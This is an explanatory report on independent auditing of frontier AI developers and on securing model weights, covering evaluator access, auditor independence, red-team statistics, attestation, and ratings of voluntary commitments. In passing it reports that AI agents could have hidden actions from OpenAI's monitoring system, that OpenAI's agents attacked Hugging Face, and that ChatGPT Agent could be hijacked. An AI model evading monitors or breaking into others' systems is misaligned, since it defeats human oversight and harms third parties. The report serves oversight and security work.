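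### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, most outside assessors had little more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessors usually had only API access, often for days and rarely for more than a few weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and the paper counts that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

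When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before METR could publish it.

Outside evaluators got deeper access over the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could inspect code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which readers could not tell what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

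On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to them publicly.

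These terms are unusually good, and they resemble AAL-2 in duration and interviews. They fall short of AAL-3, which requires full access to models, including their architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in a tier whose members need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the assessors' tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the restrictions.

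| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
| METR | Whether OpenAI has missed dangerous behaviour, and whether its own systems can detect it | Narrower than METR's own proposal; the scope of the detection study was still under discussion |
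| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under such a rule, Larkfield's auditor could publish the engineer's remark about the shared account only because the logs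 supported it.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as an employee. Both thezvi and Mother Jones conclude that the agreements fall short of that promise. They are clearly right about Apollo and Transluce, since employees do not normally need approval for each colleague they consult. METR's terms are too vague to judge.

### Whether anyone outside checks the weights

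Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will study how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company tests and monitors them, but none of these four announced assignments covers the protection of weights. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had already described outside assessment as evidence for claims about models' capabilities and safety mitigations. At Anthropic, METR may come across documents about the protection of weights, but neither company has announced a check of who can copy them.

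The METR and Redwood review came closest to a third-party security audit. CNA reports that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and an agent that copied model weights might have used the same gap. But the researchers tested whether OpenAI could see what its agents did, not who had permission to read the weight files.

Government experts have also tested product security. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that an attack combining these flaws with hijacking the agent worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The test concerned users' accounts, and the published description does not mention access to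 model weights.

Conventional security auditors check logins and permissions, and may cover some copies of the weights, but Brundage and colleagues found that assessment of AI-specific protections, including those for weights, was far less developed. Developers may commission private tests, but none of these published arrangements has produced a count like Larkfield's 59. The attention to behaviour is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but it leaves customers and governments relying mainly on developers' own statements about theft.

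### Who pays, chooses and dismisses the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting for Enron. It therefore risked losing a lot of income if it objected, and it sometimes had to judge work it had helped design.

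The usual ways to protect an auditor's independence are to keep consulting separate from auditing, make the fee independent of the result and limit how much revenue comes from one client. Other fields often see a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's revenue. A specialist auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose any they have.

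A stronger remedy is for someone else to pay, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, because little evidence compares them. They cite one exception, an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) with auditors of polluting factories in India. Auditors reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central pool. The researchers also had some readings rechecked, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

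An assessor funded by charity doesn't need the developer's fee, but still depends on the developer for access to its next model. The developer usually chooses the assessor as well, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the team. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much like the board that oversees auditors of US listed companies. Such a body could also assign auditors to developers.

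Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can also get rid of a critical auditor by not renewing the contract. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's access and funding to be secure whatever it finds, but a developer that can leave the arrangement at any time cannot credibly promise that. A fixed term of several years would help, as would a duty to publish the reasons for ending the contract early, similar to the disclosures US listed companies make when they change auditors.

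Desai, whose firm sells accredited audits, criticizes the 2026 accord for not saying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Her firm would probably gain from such rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

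### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20. Unless Apollo has grown since then, the six people at OpenAI would be about a third of its staff.

Even a strong team can examine only part of a developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of the arrangement, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compares them unfavourably with the large resident teams that examine big banks. His objection is fair if anyone treats their report as a verdict on the whole company, but six people could thoroughly check a narrow claim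 such as Larkfield's.

Some evaluators already use AI to cope with the volume. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor can safely use a program to count permissions, but should be more careful about using one to judge whether an explanation is convincing.

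Brundage and colleagues propose formal accreditation, training for academics, and teams of several firms under one lead auditor who is responsible for the whole result. Former employees of a developer could help with narrow technical tasks, even if they are too close to the company to lead the audit. Desai likewise argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals need each other's skills. The shortage of auditors should be less severe for weight security than for model behaviour, because many firms already test networks and access controls. However, these firms often don't know where a developer keeps its weights or how researchers use them.

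### When the auditor's file becomes a target

By the end of the audit, Larkfield's auditor has a list of 59 people who can access the model weights, a diagram of the network, and a description of every security flaw that Larkfield has not yet fixed. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to decide whom to bribe. An auditor with several developers as clients would have this information about each of them, and its systems might be easier to break into than any of theirs.

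The simplest protection is to leave the evidence with the developer. CNA reports that in the METR and Redwood pilot, the researchers worked on devices issued by OpenAI that "never left the premises". Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing sensitive information among auditors, so that no single auditor holds all of it, and making auditors legally liable for leaks.

METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so.

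If all the evidence stays on Larkfield's computers, Larkfield can see what the auditor is looking at and might alter files before anyone checks the audit. The auditor could keep a hash of each file to expose such changes. It could also replace the 59 names with codes and leave the key to the codes at Larkfield. A second auditor could then repeat the count on site. A thief who broke into the first auditor's office would find only codes and hashes.

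## Technical tests and proofs of security

Larkfield's auditor counted the people who could already reach the weights. A developer can test whether an intruder could also steal them by hiring people to try. It can also use chips that produce signed reports of the software they are running. Both methods give outsiders stronger evidence than the developer's word, if they know what each method covered.

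### Hiring people to steal a dummy file

RAND advises developers to commission red-team exercises, in which outside specialists imitate the attackers most likely to want the weights. Suppose Larkfield hires a team of five for six weeks. To keep real weights off the testers' laptops, Larkfield stores a dummy file next to the real ones, with the same size and permissions, and the team succeeds if it gets the dummy out of Larkfield's systems. The size matters because removing a one-page file would show only that the testers can reach the storage, not that they could take out terabytes unnoticed.

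The contract also lists the methods the team may use. The 31 attack vectors that RAND's SL3 controls address make a convenient checklist. If Larkfield lets its testers try only 12 of them, customers learn nothing about the other 19 from a good result. The security staff on duty should not know the test dates, since people who expect an attack watch more closely than usual.

A team that starts from the public internet may spend all six weeks without getting past the login page. Larkfield would learn more by giving the team an ordinary employee's account, or control of one server, as if an earlier attack had worked. In an exfiltration test, the testers start with access to the dummy file and try only to get it out. They can check a hardware cap on outgoing data with one measurement per route. They need to repeat the test of whether the security team notices a file leaving slowly, because detection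 is partly luck.

### What a failed attack proves

If the testers steal the dummy file, they have shown that at least one route to the weights was open. A failure to steal it is harder to interpret, because the testers may have been unlucky or missed something.

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time:

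p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failed attacks, that gives about 26%. Larkfield could therefore withstand ten attacks in a row even if its system lets in one attacker in four.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Work, at 30 person-weeks per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 7 months |
| 10 | 26% | 6 years |
| 14 | 19% | 8 years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 34 years |
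| 299 | Just under 1% | About 170 years |

Fourteen failed attacks would support RAND's lowest score, which covers a chance of success of up to 20%. Getting below 5% takes 59 failed attacks. Even at 5%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attackers of the same quality succeeded.

Real tests rarely meet the assumptions that attempts are independent and the system stays the same. If the same five people attack ten times with the same tools, they will probably overlook the same weaknesses, so their ten failures may provide little more evidence of security than one. Larkfield would learn more by hiring different firms and giving them different starting points. It also keeps changing its systems, so a failed attack from last year is weaker evidence about the network it runs now.

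A company may be tempted to leave a successful attempt out of its results. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. Larkfield can fix the fault, but it can't then drop that attempt and report nine failed ones. It needs new attempts against the repaired system.

### Why commercial tests say little about states

The calculation holds only for attackers like the testers. Larkfield's test takes 30 person-weeks of work. RAND's OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, takes 5,200, and an OC5 operation, with 1,000 people for two years, takes 104,000, about 3,500 times as much as the test. Running 3,500 short tests would not match an OC5 operation, because attackers in a long operation can build on what they learn and wait years for an opening.

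Hired testers also have to obey the law. The methods that RAND lists for stealing weights include extortion, planting staff, corrupting suppliers and armed break-ins. A tester can offer an employee a pretend bribe with the company's permission, but can't threaten the employee's family. RAND also cites the Swiss firm Crypto AG, which American and German intelligence secretly bought and used for decades to get classified information from dozens of countries. A government could have passed many penetration tests while using the firm's compromised cipher machines.

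Larkfield can narrow the gap between its testers and a state's hackers by giving the testers what a state would have obtained for itself. The testers may not be able to find an unknown flaw in the server software, but Larkfield can give them the control of the server that such a flaw would allow, then see whether the next layer of defence holds. This tests one layer at a time and does not show how likely a state is to get that far. Government hackers could imitate a state more closely, though they would probably not use their best methods in a test that a company could watch.

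### Remote attestation step by step

Larkfield runs its models in rented data centres, so it also has to worry about the people who operate the machines. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data hidden from a machine's own operator while a program is using it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check that this protection is on before handing over the key to the weights. It works in four steps:

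1. **A key in the chip.** During manufacturing, the chip maker fixes a secret key in each chip. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to recognise the chip's signature.
2. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and stores the hashes where the machine's operator can't change them.
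3. **A signed report.** The outside checker sends a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. **The outside check.** The checker confirms that the certificate is genuine and still valid, and that the hashes match a list of approved software. Only then does the checker release the decryption key.

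A typical AI server needs two such reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system for running AI confidentially that uses one report from the main processor and one from the accelerator. The first contains the start-up measurements, and the second shows that the accelerator is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode.

An auditor could use these reports to check which software handles Larkfield's weights without relying on Larkfield's staff. Because a hash doesn't show what a program does, the auditor would also have to read the source code, build the program independently and get the same hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of the evidence also depends on how good the protected hardware is, how current the approved list is, and how far the checker trusts the chip maker.

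### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report is good evidence that a particular chip started with particular software, but not that the software is safe. If Larkfield approves a program with a flaw that lets customers extract the weights, it will still produce the approved hash every time. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws among the things NVIDIA's design does not cover, along with networks and storage outside the protected hardware.

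Attestation also covers only the chips that someone asks about. Larkfield could supply valid reports for 8,000 chips while another 200 in a different building run an unprotected copy of the weights. The auditor would still need purchase records, invoices and site visits to find those 200.

A valid report also does not rule out that someone has opened the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI bear on each other, explains that the protected areas in these chips are designed to withstand attacks by software, such as a hostile operating system. Someone with physical access and the right laboratory may be able to extract the chip's secret key and use it to sign false reports, and the outside checker would see a valid signature.

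Sellers can be less careful about these limits. Corvex (2026), which rents out AI servers, announced a product that releases keys only after attestation and said of its protection for weights, "it's a certainty." The product removes a real risk, since the company that runs the servers can no longer simply read the weights from memory. But attackers may be able to open the hardware, so "certainty" is too strong.

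### Gaps in current accelerators

Attestation can now cover more chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still identified the central limitation as the lack of support for several accelerators working together. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that encrypt the links between accelerators and let an outsider verify the whole system. This is a large improvement for running finished models. But a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators spread over many systems, and protection inside each system does not by itself secure the network between them.

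CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, plans to offer NVIDIA's next version of this protection on Rubin systems, which it expects in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to start with a limited set of machines.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, encrypting the path between processor and accelerator slows a small language model by less than 7% and has almost no effect on larger ones, though these figures are for running models, not training them.

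Some weaknesses will be harder to remove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists side channels and the cryptography built into the hardware among them. If researchers break that cryptography, the owner has to replace the chips, which could take years for a developer with 100,000 accelerators.

Blackwell depends partly on the host's processor, so the checker also has to trust two chips and often two manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the checker does not need to trust the main processor. Ascend-CC is still some way from being a product that developers can order.

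### The Weight Custody Manifest

More and more customers want to run a developer's model on their own machines, for example in a cloud that stays within one country. Once the weights are there, a contract can forbid copying but can't prevent it. The Weight Custody Manifest, the standard that OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses attestation to decide when the customer's machines may decrypt the weights.

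As Help Net Security describes the process, the customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key. The machine returns signed evidence that ties the challenge to the software it is running and to a temporary key for the reply. The broker sends the decryption key only if all the evidence passes its checks, and encrypts it so that only that software can open it. The developer can withdraw access later, but this does not recover weights that someone has already copied.

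The public demonstration is much weaker than this description suggests. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process on one computer, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration and the 91 checks in the test suite exercise the protocol's logic, but neither uses a real chip.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help an auditor match a program to its source code, but they don't show whether the hardware protects secrets. Both results are self-reported, and no outside laboratory appears to have published an assessment of the standard.

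An independent assessor could set up the real hardware, then give the broker unapproved software, a withdrawn certificate and an old report, and check that it refuses each one. A second team would try to extract a key from the chip. The second test matters more because the broker can't tell a stolen key from a legitimate one. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem and refers to published research on physical attacks.

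The company has also worked with AMD and Intel on TRACE, a common format for recording what an AI system did after it started. OPAQUE (2026) says the record covers what software ran, what policies applied and what tools an AI agent used. This could fill a gap in attestation, which mostly describes how a machine started. All three companies sell products that the format would help promote, so buyers should also want outside tests of it.

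### Proving security to a rival state

Governments might one day agree to limit how they use their most capable models. Such an agreement would depend on keeping model weights secure, because inspectors can monitor only the copies they know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests preventing weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

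While a company's customers usually assume that it is careless at worst, a rival government has to assume that the other side will cheat, with a state's resources and full physical control of the machines. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against such an opponent. For example, if a chip reports its own location, a state that extracts the chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

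Trust in the manufacturer is also a problem. NVIDIA and Huawei have both built or announced confidential computing features, but China might suspect the US government of having influence over NVIDIA's keys, and the United States would have the same worry about China and Huawei's keys. An attestation report that satisfies a commercial customer, such as a bank, may therefore do little to reassure either government.

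Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would deal with undeclared chips by tracking production and sales rather than searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a state could spread its work across many small sites. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would also help.

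Tamper-proof hardware might eventually reduce the need for visits. One proposal would add a secure processor to each accelerator, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that confidential computing still needed more research before governments could rely on it for this purpose.

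### Inspection without giving away secrets

A foreign inspector's notes would be even more dangerous than an auditor's file, and an inspector allowed to read the weights could steal them. States would therefore want checks that establish one narrow fact and reveal little else. A cap on outgoing data suits such checks well, because inspectors can examine the cables and measure the flow without seeing any code.

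Confidential computing could allow more detailed checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a program, approved by both sides, that lets an inspector run agreed tests on a model but not read its individual weights. The UK's AISI piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Anthropic took part willingly, though, so the pilot is weak evidence about what would work between hostile governments.

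Another option is a data centre that both sides trust, where each country's inspectors rerun a sample of the other's declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since each government would have to believe that the other could not obtain its secrets through the data centre.

A rival's inspector who finds a way to steal model weights may keep quiet and use it, so a clean report from that inspector is poor evidence that the weights are safe. Chip counts do not have this problem, because an inspector who finds extra chips has every reason to report them. To test weight security, neutral testers could instead try to steal a dummy file and tell both governments only whether they succeeded. If they did, the rival would learn that a way in exists, so the country under test would want time to close it before the result was shared.

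## Judging voluntary commitments from public evidence

Most people who depend on a developer's security cannot send in an auditor or hire testers, so they have only the developer's promise and whatever the company publishes about keeping it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) shows how much such evidence can establish by scoring 16 companies against the 2023 commitments.

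### The wording of the 2023 promise

The part of the White House text about model weights has a heading and three sentences. Companies agree to treat weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to them, run an insider threat programme and store the weights securely. Almost every phrase leaves room for dispute.

| Words of the promise | What two assessors could disagree about |
|---|---|
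| "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | How much to invest, and whether money spent on useless safeguards counts |
| "proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Whether this includes a model that customers already use through an API |
| "core intellectual property for their business" | How well the company protects its other intellectual property |
| "those whose job function requires it" | Who decides what a job requires |
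| "a robust insider threat detection program" | What the programme must detect, and how quickly |
| "an appropriately secure environment" | Which attackers it should keep out |
| "reduce the risk of unsanctioned release" | By how much, since even a lock on the door reduces the risk |

The rule on access comes closest to being testable. Giving an employee access to the weights when they have never needed them for work would clearly breach it, although the company decides what each job requires. The promise also requires the insider programme to match the protection given to the company's most valuable trade secrets. An auditor with inside access could compare the two, but a company would pass even if it protected all its secrets badly.

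The promise covers only some models. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore didn't cover the weights of a company's next model if that model would still be weaker than GPT-4. The September version covers models more powerful than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". If "current" refers to the date of signing, this includes every more powerful model the company has built since. If it refers to today, a finished model is no longer covered once it becomes the company's best, because it can't be more powerful than itself. The text allows this second reading, though nobody can have intended it.

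The promise also lapses once regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. It names nobody to decide when that has happened.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text, and scored 16 companies on them. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Three of the indicators concern model weights: whether the company has security controls for them, has an insider threat programme, and limits access to staff who need it.

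The researchers accepted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They started with documents such as safety policies, technical reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to find more and reviewed the pages it returned. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people answering at random would agree on about half, so the questions left a good deal to judgement. All four researchers discussed the other 117 until they settled on an answer.

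A company got a point for weight security only if it described measures specific to its weights or, for the insider programme, to its models or AI services. Cohere had published that it used SOC 2 and limited access to its cloud infrastructure, but it got no points for these because they were general security measures. Inflection restricted access to data and code but didn't mention weights. IBM and Nvidia sold relevant security services but hadn't clearly disclosed that they used them for their own models. Meta had announced plans to detect insider threats but hadn't shown that it had started.

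### Eight points out of 48

The average score across all 30 indicators was 52%. Apple had the lowest score, 13%, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each had 83%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the other five earned a total of eight points.

| Company | Controls for weights | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Total |
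|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The other 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 16** | **4** | **1** | **3** | **8** |

OpenAI earned its points by describing research environments designed to protect weights and a service called AccessManager that controls who can use them. Microsoft described model-specific security controls and said it searches logs of access requests for anomalies. Anthropic was the only company to describe an insider risk programme.

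With so few points, a single scoring decision can shift the average. Google got its point for access controls that let in only staff with a business need, but the explanation for that score doesn't mention model weights. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure and got zero because the statement wasn't specific to weights. A stricter reading of Google's statement would lower the average to 15%, and a more generous reading of Cohere's would raise it to 19%.

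The paper also contradicts itself about Palantir's score for weight security. Its summary table gives zero, but its detailed scorecard gives all three points by default, because the authors don't believe Palantir develops frontier models. The choice of companies affects the average even more than this discrepancy does.

| Companies counted | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, with Palantir at zero | 8 of 48 | 17% |
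| All 16, with Palantir's default points | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| The 15 others, leaving out Palantir | 8 of 45 | 18% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 8 of 18 | 44% |

The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include most of the signatories that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal from. Their average of 44% is still low, but the 17% figure is a poor measure of frontier developers because it mostly covers companies that were not at the frontier.

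Default points also affected other commitments. Watermarking (marking audio and images as AI-generated) scored 92%, partly because companies whose main models produce neither received full marks by default. The seven companies whose models produce audio or images averaged 84%, so watermarking would still have ranked first. Watermarking is also easier to publicise, since a company can advertise it to customers but gains little from describing how it monitors its own staff.

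The choice of model was another problem. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, but anyone can download the weights of Meta's (Llama 3.3) and Stability AI's (Stable Diffusion 3.5). The promise concerns unreleased weights, so it would have been better to ask how these two companies protected the models they were still training.

### How much a zero tells an outsider

A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on what their models can do, but not on how they guard the weights. A company could therefore keep its promise in full and still score zero.

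How much anyone should infer from silence depends on how often companies with good security talk about it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a company has an insider threat programme, and that a company with one would publish the fact only 10% of the time. A company without one has nothing to publish. After finding nothing, the outsider should lower the estimate to:

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) = 68%

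A company's silence barely changes the estimated chance that it has a programme. If companies with a programme published the fact 90% of the time, the same calculation would put that chance at 19%, and silence would be a serious warning. Only one of the 16 companies had published evidence of a programme, and the scores don't show whether very few had one or very few chose to discuss it.

Secrecy can also be sensible, because a company that explains how it detects insider threats may help them avoid detection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose because they made high-profile public promises and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could reveal more without weakening their security.

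Their reply is persuasive for simple facts. A spy would already assume that Anthropic has an insider risk programme, and would learn almost nothing useful from having it confirmed. The reply is less persuasive as a defence of the scores, because a company that could safely have published something may still have had no obligation to. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that companies broke this promise, though they are good evidence that the public couldn't check it.

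The points awarded are also open to doubt, because the researchers usually had to rely on a company's own description of its practices. A company could earn all three points with one well-written paragraph. Larkfield's claim that fewer than 50 people could access its weights would have earned the point for limited access, even though the auditor later counted 59.

The scores also don't show that the promise changed anything. The AI search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. A safeguard introduced in March 2023 could therefore earn a point, even though the company would have had it without the promise.

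Asking companies directly is another way to find out more. Wang and colleagues describe an *MIT Technology Review* article by Melissa Heikkilä, who contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed. Every company except Inflection replied, but the answers were brief, and she had to rely on what the companies chose to tell her.

### Three recommendations for future promises

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A company that used the word "robust", for example, would have to specify a test for it. They suggest putting the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

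They also want commitments to fit the company. All 16 signatories made essentially the same promises, although some barely develop models. The White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent were more tailored, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. To protect model weights, a company that trains frontier models could promise to secure its training infrastructure, while one that only runs other companies' models could promise to secure the copies it receives.

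Finally, companies should have to show the public what they have done, for instance in a report six months after signing, and make clear what they changed because of the promise. The paper praises a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken, but doesn't treat the page as proof that the company has kept them.

The reporting duty would help outsiders most. If every signatory had to state whether it had an insider threat programme, failing to answer would be a breach, and a false answer would be easier to challenge than a vague promise. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, so important claims would also need an independent audit.

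### Later ratings of security policies

By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had seven possible scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher proposed the scores for security, and others checked them for consistency.

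Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment among them on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark, which the paper calls aspirational, is demanding.

Stelling and colleagues scored each company's security goals separately from its security measures. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for goals because it described the attackers that each level of security should stop. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Google DeepMind and Meta each got 75% for goals, and OpenAI 10%. The scores for measures were very different, and they also differ from the scores for the 2023 promise.

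| Company | Wang and colleagues: points for weight security, end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: security measures, end of 2025 | Main reason for the 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 of 3 | 74% | Nearly three pages of detail, including encryption standards |
| Microsoft | 2 of 3 | 49% | Specific measures for high-risk models |
| Anthropic | 2 of 3 | 40% | Detail for one of its security levels, but only broad outcomes for the next |
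| OpenAI | 2 of 3 | 40% | Detail for "High" capability models, but not for "Critical" ones |
| Meta | 0 of 3 | 10% | Almost no detail |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0% | A statement that it has "appropriate information security standards" |

Amazon rose from one point out of three to the top because Stelling and colleagues rewarded detailed commitments. Amazon's framework names the encryption it uses and the certification of the service that stores its keys. These details are useful, but encryption doesn't stop people who are allowed to use the key, and a reader still needs to know how many of them there are. Meta's two scores in the same study are even further apart, because it described its security goals much better than how it would achieve them.

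The companies gave less evidence that their measures would work. Amazon scored 50% for this because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify their security measures, and each scored 25% for it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, looks at a wider range of evidence than safety frameworks alone. Its AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six areas, according to Stelling and colleagues. One of the index's supporting documents compares eight companies' policies with the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models. It describes each company's wording but doesn't give a separate mark for security.

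The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic states which attackers its ASL-3 security standard is and is not meant to stop, but describes its measures as broad outcomes, without measurable protocols. OpenAI gives only illustrative examples of safeguards. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 without listing the measures for each, because it expects them to change. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

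The ratings differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that the Future of Life Institute rates Google DeepMind higher, and that a third rating, AI Lab Watch, gives it 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, since the other two ratings also count evidence such as safety research and reports on individual models. The narrower rating is more useful for finding out what a company has committed to do. Neither approach tests security directly, for example by checking an access list or trying to copy a file.

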